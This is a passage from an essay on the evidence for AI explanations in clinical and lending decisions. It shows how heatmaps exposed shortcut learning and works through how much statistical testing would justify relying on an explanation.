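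Reviews of the wider literature report mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance, of which five found an improvement, six no effect and two harm. In one of the more careful experiments in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight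 clinicians give to an AI's advice, without necessarily making them better at recognising wrong advice.

### Defects that explanations revealed

Explanations have a better record with developers. Heatmaps helped reveal the COVID-19 classifiers' reliance on laterality markers, and John Zech and colleagues had found a similar weakness in pneumonia classifiers in 2018. They trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and its heatmaps highlighted the corners of the images, where technicians place a metal marker. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from another, so a classifier could score well just by recognising the hospital. Similarly, a probe could score well on the triage messages just by recognising which of the two sources each message came from.

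The approach also works on newer models. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) used explanations based on named visual concepts to study a model that classifies skin lesions. The explanations suggested that blue and purple markings on the skin influenced the model. Dermatologists often mark lesions with purple ink. The researchers predicted that adding such markings to images of plain skin would raise the model's score, and it did.

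In each case, the explanation only had to suggest an experiment, so a misleading heatmap would have wasted some of the researchers' time, but one shown beside a patient's scan can contribute to a wrong diagnosis. Developers can also compare many cases. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that explanations mostly help with systematic errors like these, since random ones are much harder to identify.

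These successes don't show how often explanations miss a defect, because unnoticed shortcuts don't get published. They also don't show that explanations were necessary, since testing a classifier at another hospital can reveal some of the same faults. Adebayo and Muelly's experiments showed that explanations are poor at revealing shortcuts that nobody suspected beforehand.

### Debugging, audits, live advice and appeals

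The evidence most clearly supports using explanations for debugging, as long as developers test what the explanations suggest. An auditor with access to the model and its data can do the same, and can reasonably demand a repair once an experiment confirms a fault. Normal-looking explanations are not grounds for clearing a model. An auditor who receives only heatmaps can't run the experiments needed to check them.

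When an AI gives advice during a live decision, the evidence doesn't justify relying on explanations, even faithful ones, to help people catch its mistakes. The evidence supports Ghassemi's warning about false hope at the bedside fairly well on this point. A hospital may still have a good reason to display explanations, because some formats improve average accuracy. It would need to run a trial with its own staff and report results separately for cases in which the AI was wrong, since an overall gain can hide a large loss in those cases.

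An applicant who has been refused a loan needs to know what to dispute or change, not whether to follow the AI. A false reason could lead her to pay off a debt that had no effect on the refusal. Accuracy therefore matters more here than persuasiveness, but the clinical trials don't measure whether explanations help people correct an error or win an appeal. The case for explanations in credit rests on the applicant's legal right to the true reasons and on the lender's ability to check them by rerunning the model. Even with the true reasons, she would need someone with the power to reverse the refusal.

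## How much testing would justify relying on an explanation?

A hospital that tests an explanation display on its own staff has to decide how many cases are enough, and so does a lender that checks its refusal notices. People who hold the three views disagree partly because they expect different answers.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose an explanation method fails with probability *p* on each case, and the cases are independent. It gets through *n* cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a failure rate above *p* at 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%:

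(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Excluding a failure rate above 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and excluding one above 0.1% takes 2,995. The 95% means that a method with a failure rate above *p* would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that a method that passed has a failure rate of *p* or less, which also depends on how plausible such a rate was before the test.

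A test needs more trials if some of them fail. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests controllers that learn by trial and error, sets an easier target, showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. This takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good would pass too many bad methods. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) uses a bound that holds whenever the tester stops, but it requires somewhat more trials.

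### Only the model's errors count

If an explanation is supposed to protect people from a model's mistakes, it should be tested on cases where the model is wrong. A trial succeeds if a reader who sees the output and its explanation realises that the output is wrong. The more often a model errs, the fewer cases are needed. To collect 299 errors, a hospital needs about 5,980 cases if the model errs in 5% of them, and 29,900 if it errs in 1%. Around half of the flags in the three-site X-ray study were false alarms, so a few hundred flags would contain enough errors.

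The hospital must know the right answer in all 5,980 cases to find the errors. It must also show readers some correct outputs, without saying which ones are correct, because a display that made readers doubt every output would expose every error without helping them tell errors from correct outputs.

Published studies with readers contain far fewer errors. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the AI that reasoned step by step got about four of its 20 cases wrong. Even if its reasoning had exposed all four, the result would have been weak evidence, since a method that misses half of all errors would still expose all four about 6% of the time. The melanoma experiment had 623 participants, but each saw only two wrong answers. More participants give a better estimate of how people respond to those errors, but provide little information about how people would respond to others.

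Tests that don't involve human readers can be much larger. Anani and colleagues found that sampling did not limit their ability to certify that a circuit is stable, because each trial is only a program run. But a stable circuit does not necessarily help people notice errors.

A developer could produce errors faster by planting a shortcut in a model, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much a test score depends on the mixture of cases. An image classifier that is right about 95% of cats and 85% of dogs scores 94% on a test set with nine cats to every dog, and 86% if the proportions are reversed. Neither score applies to a country with about four cats to every three dogs, where the classifier would score 90.7%. Similarly, if a heatmap exposes most errors caused by markers but few caused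 by faint disease, a test made up mostly of marker errors will make it look much better than it is.

### From a wrong output to a harmful decision

Suppose that a model is wrong in 5% of cases, its explanation fails to reveal 30% of those errors, and users accept 90% of the wrong outputs that the explanation hasn't exposed. The share of all cases that end in a harmful decision is:

0.05 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 1.35%

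These figures are made up, but the calculation shows which one a hospital has to measure carefully. If the explanation tends to fail in the same cases as the model and misses 80% of the errors, the result is:

0.05 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 3.6%

A developer who measures how often the explanation fails across all cases, whether the model is right or wrong, could easily report 30% when the relevant figure is 80%. If the explanation fails in about 27% of cases where the model is right and 80% where it is wrong, the overall failure rate is 30%, because the model is wrong in only one case in 20. Among 10,000 decisions, the developer would predict 135 harmful ones, but the hospital would get 360.

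Both calculations also assume that users reject every error the explanation exposes. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, many clinicians followed biased models even when heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs. If users accepted a quarter of the exposed errors, the 1.35% would rise to about 2.2%.

### Why the explanation and the model fail together

Engineers have long hoped to build very reliable systems by combining parts that fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli work through an example with three separately written programs that vote on each output. Each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the chance that at least two fail in the same run during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything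 from zero to about 1 in 100.

Experiments have not supported the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe one in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another program is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams never spoke.

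These were ordinary programs, so the evidence applies to explanation methods only by analogy. But an explanation method is usually much less independent of its model than those programs were of each other. Grad-CAM uses the same radiograph, channels and weights as the classifier. If the image is blurred and the network doesn't detect some fluid, the heatmap can't show the fluid either. If the network mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung, a faithful heatmap would highlight the fold, which is where the reader expects to see that edge, so it would describe the model correctly but still hide the error. This may partly explain why wrong flags in the three-site study usually came with plausible maps.

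A check is more likely to catch what the model missed if it uses different information, such as a blood test, a second sensor's reading, or the opinion of a radiologist who reads the film before seeing the AI's answer. Littlewood and Strigini report that using separately developed programs improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the programs failed independently. A hospital that adds a second check should therefore measure how many errors the check catches among those the explanation missed, not among all errors.

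### Failure rates that testing cannot demonstrate

The most critical equipment in civil aircraft is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

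Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With one copy, the first failure would take over a million years on average. With 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because testers find the frequent faults first and the remaining ones take increasingly long to appear.

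Testers can't avoid the problem by multiplying the failure rates of two parts, since they would have to show that the parts fail independently. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers could wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently. A developer who multiplies a model's error rate by an explanation's miss rate would also have to show that the two are independent, and could make the same mistake.

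Few explanations need to meet such a target, partly because EASA keeps machine learning out of the most critical functions for now. Testing can demonstrate more modest targets. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives a requirement for a component that detects a type of airfield sign, which must miss the sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. About 15,000 operations without a miss would demonstrate this at 95% confidence. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which revisits the pair's earlier paper, argues that testing has no fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence. The paper also notes that simulation has made very long tests practical, which shifts the doubt to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the software that checks the results can be trusted.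 This doubt is particularly serious for explanations because there is usually no known correct answer to check them against.

### When passing more tests proves less

The bound of 3/p assumes that the trials are independent, but 299 errors might come from 30 patients, or from consecutive frames of one video. If the errors all have the same cause, such as a marker in the corner, the hospital has in effect tested one kind of error 299 times.

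Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study how confidence in software changes when its tests may not be independent. Their safety target, taken from a British nuclear power station, is at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Under the usual assumption of independence, showing this at 99% confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests. They then consider an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that successes come in clusters, and calculate the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As the software passes more tests, this confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

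The fall occurs because an endless run of successes could mean either that the software is excellent or that the tests are too easy or marked wrongly. If the tests are so similar that they all succeed or fail together, software that misses the target could still have up to a 99.99% chance of passing them all, however many there are. The assessor can't find out whether the software or the tests explain the successes by running more tests of the same kind. For an explanation display, the hospital would learn more from errors at another site, or from readers who weren't involved in its design.

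### What earlier evidence and field data add

Assessors seldom start from nothing. They may know that an explanation method worked on earlier models, and Bayesian statistics can combine this with new tests. But the gain is smaller than people tend to expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects. For someone who began with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is:

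(n + 1) / (n + 2)

By the same reasoning, an explanation method that worked on ten earlier models has a 1 in 12 chance of failing on the eleventh, even if the new model is similar to the others. Time without failures is also weak evidence for extreme claims. After 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer with no earlier opinion should give an even chance to another 1,000 hours without one. To justify a claim of a million failure-free hours after such a short test, the observer would have had to believe it almost as strongly before the test.

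Field data can supply the missing cases after release if someone records the right details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a monitor that can stop a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only that there were four failures, an assessor doesn't know how many were missed dangers, and even cautious attempts to allow for this can produce claims that are much too optimistic. A safe outcome after an intervention doesn't show that the intervention was necessary, so investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

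Hospitals would face both problems. A record that a doctor followed wrong advice doesn't show whether the explanation hid the error or the doctor ignored a clear warning. If the explanation leads the doctor to reject the advice, the hospital still has to find out whether the advice was wrong. While it collects these records, the hospital could limit the risk by starting with a few departments and expanding as the evidence grows. Salako and Muhammad describe similar staged deployment for self-driving cars.

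*CUBICS* (2026) proposes keeping a separate estimate, and its uncertainty, for each learned component in each situation, such as a type of weather or lighting. This prevents good results on clear days from hiding bad ones in fog. But with a 1% target, each of ten situations would need 299 errors. A model that errs 5% of the time would need nearly 60,000 cases to produce them all.

### New inputs and retrained models

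The count applies to one model and one mixture of cases. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the model may make different kinds of errors. When only the proportions change, the hospital can reweight its old results, as Wiesbrock's testers could have done with their cats and dogs. It can't reweight results for a kind of error the first test didn't include.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that was tested in autumn and winter and will continue into spring and summer. An assessor with good reason to believe that the new conditions are no more dangerous can count some of the earlier evidence and do fewer new tests. This would be hard to argue for an explanation display at a new hospital, given how differently the X-ray classifier performed at Stanford.

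Retraining is worse, because the old trials tested a different model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault of any size, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be a long run without failures. A hospital that retrained its model every month and repeated the trials each time would need about 72,000 cases a year with known answers. It could save some of this work by reusing a set of cases that the developer never uses for training. The retrained model would still make new errors on those cases, and readers would have to judge the new explanations.

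### Prove it, rely on it less, or test the model

Supporters of proof can reply that a proof makes most of the trials unnecessary. Ray and Thakkar calculate that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about 3 billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs that occur in use, testers need only 3 million runs on the rest, and if it covers all but a millionth, they need 3,000. But testers must know how often each input occurs, which is realistic for some control software but not for radiographs. A proof that certain pixels were sufficient for a flag also doesn't reduce the number of errors readers have to see, because it holds for false alarms too. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

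Those who favour safety cases would accept a weaker claim about the explanation. A developer who claims only that it exposes at least half of the model's errors needs to test it on just five errors, provided it exposes all five. A method that misses 30% of errors meets that claim but would usually fail such a short test, so the developer would want about 40 errors and allow for some misses. This would take 800 cases instead of 5,980. But if the explanation missed half the errors, 2.25% of cases would still end in harmful decisions, and other safeguards would have to deal with those. If they can't, Littlewood and Strigini's advice for software in general also applies here, which is either to set a less demanding target openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk, or not to deploy the system.

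The third reply is to test the model instead of the explanation. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certificate that limits a model's failure probability over a stated range of inputs, without access to its internals, and leaves explainability to other rules. The harm calculation partly supports this reply. If users accept 90% of wrong outputs when they see no explanation, cutting the model's error rate from 5% to 1.5% reduces harm as much as an explanation that exposes 70% of the errors. If the explanation exposes only 20%, cutting the error rate to 4% is enough. Tests don't improve a model by themselves, but they show developers which errors to work on.

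Better tests of the model don't help a lender that has to give applicants true reasons. However, some claims about reasons are easy to test, because the lender doesn't need human readers or the correct decision on each applicant. It can take 2,995 random refusals, change the stated factor in each file and rerun the model. If the score improves every time, the lender can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of its notices name a factor that makes no difference. It would still have to show separately that those factors were the principal reasons.
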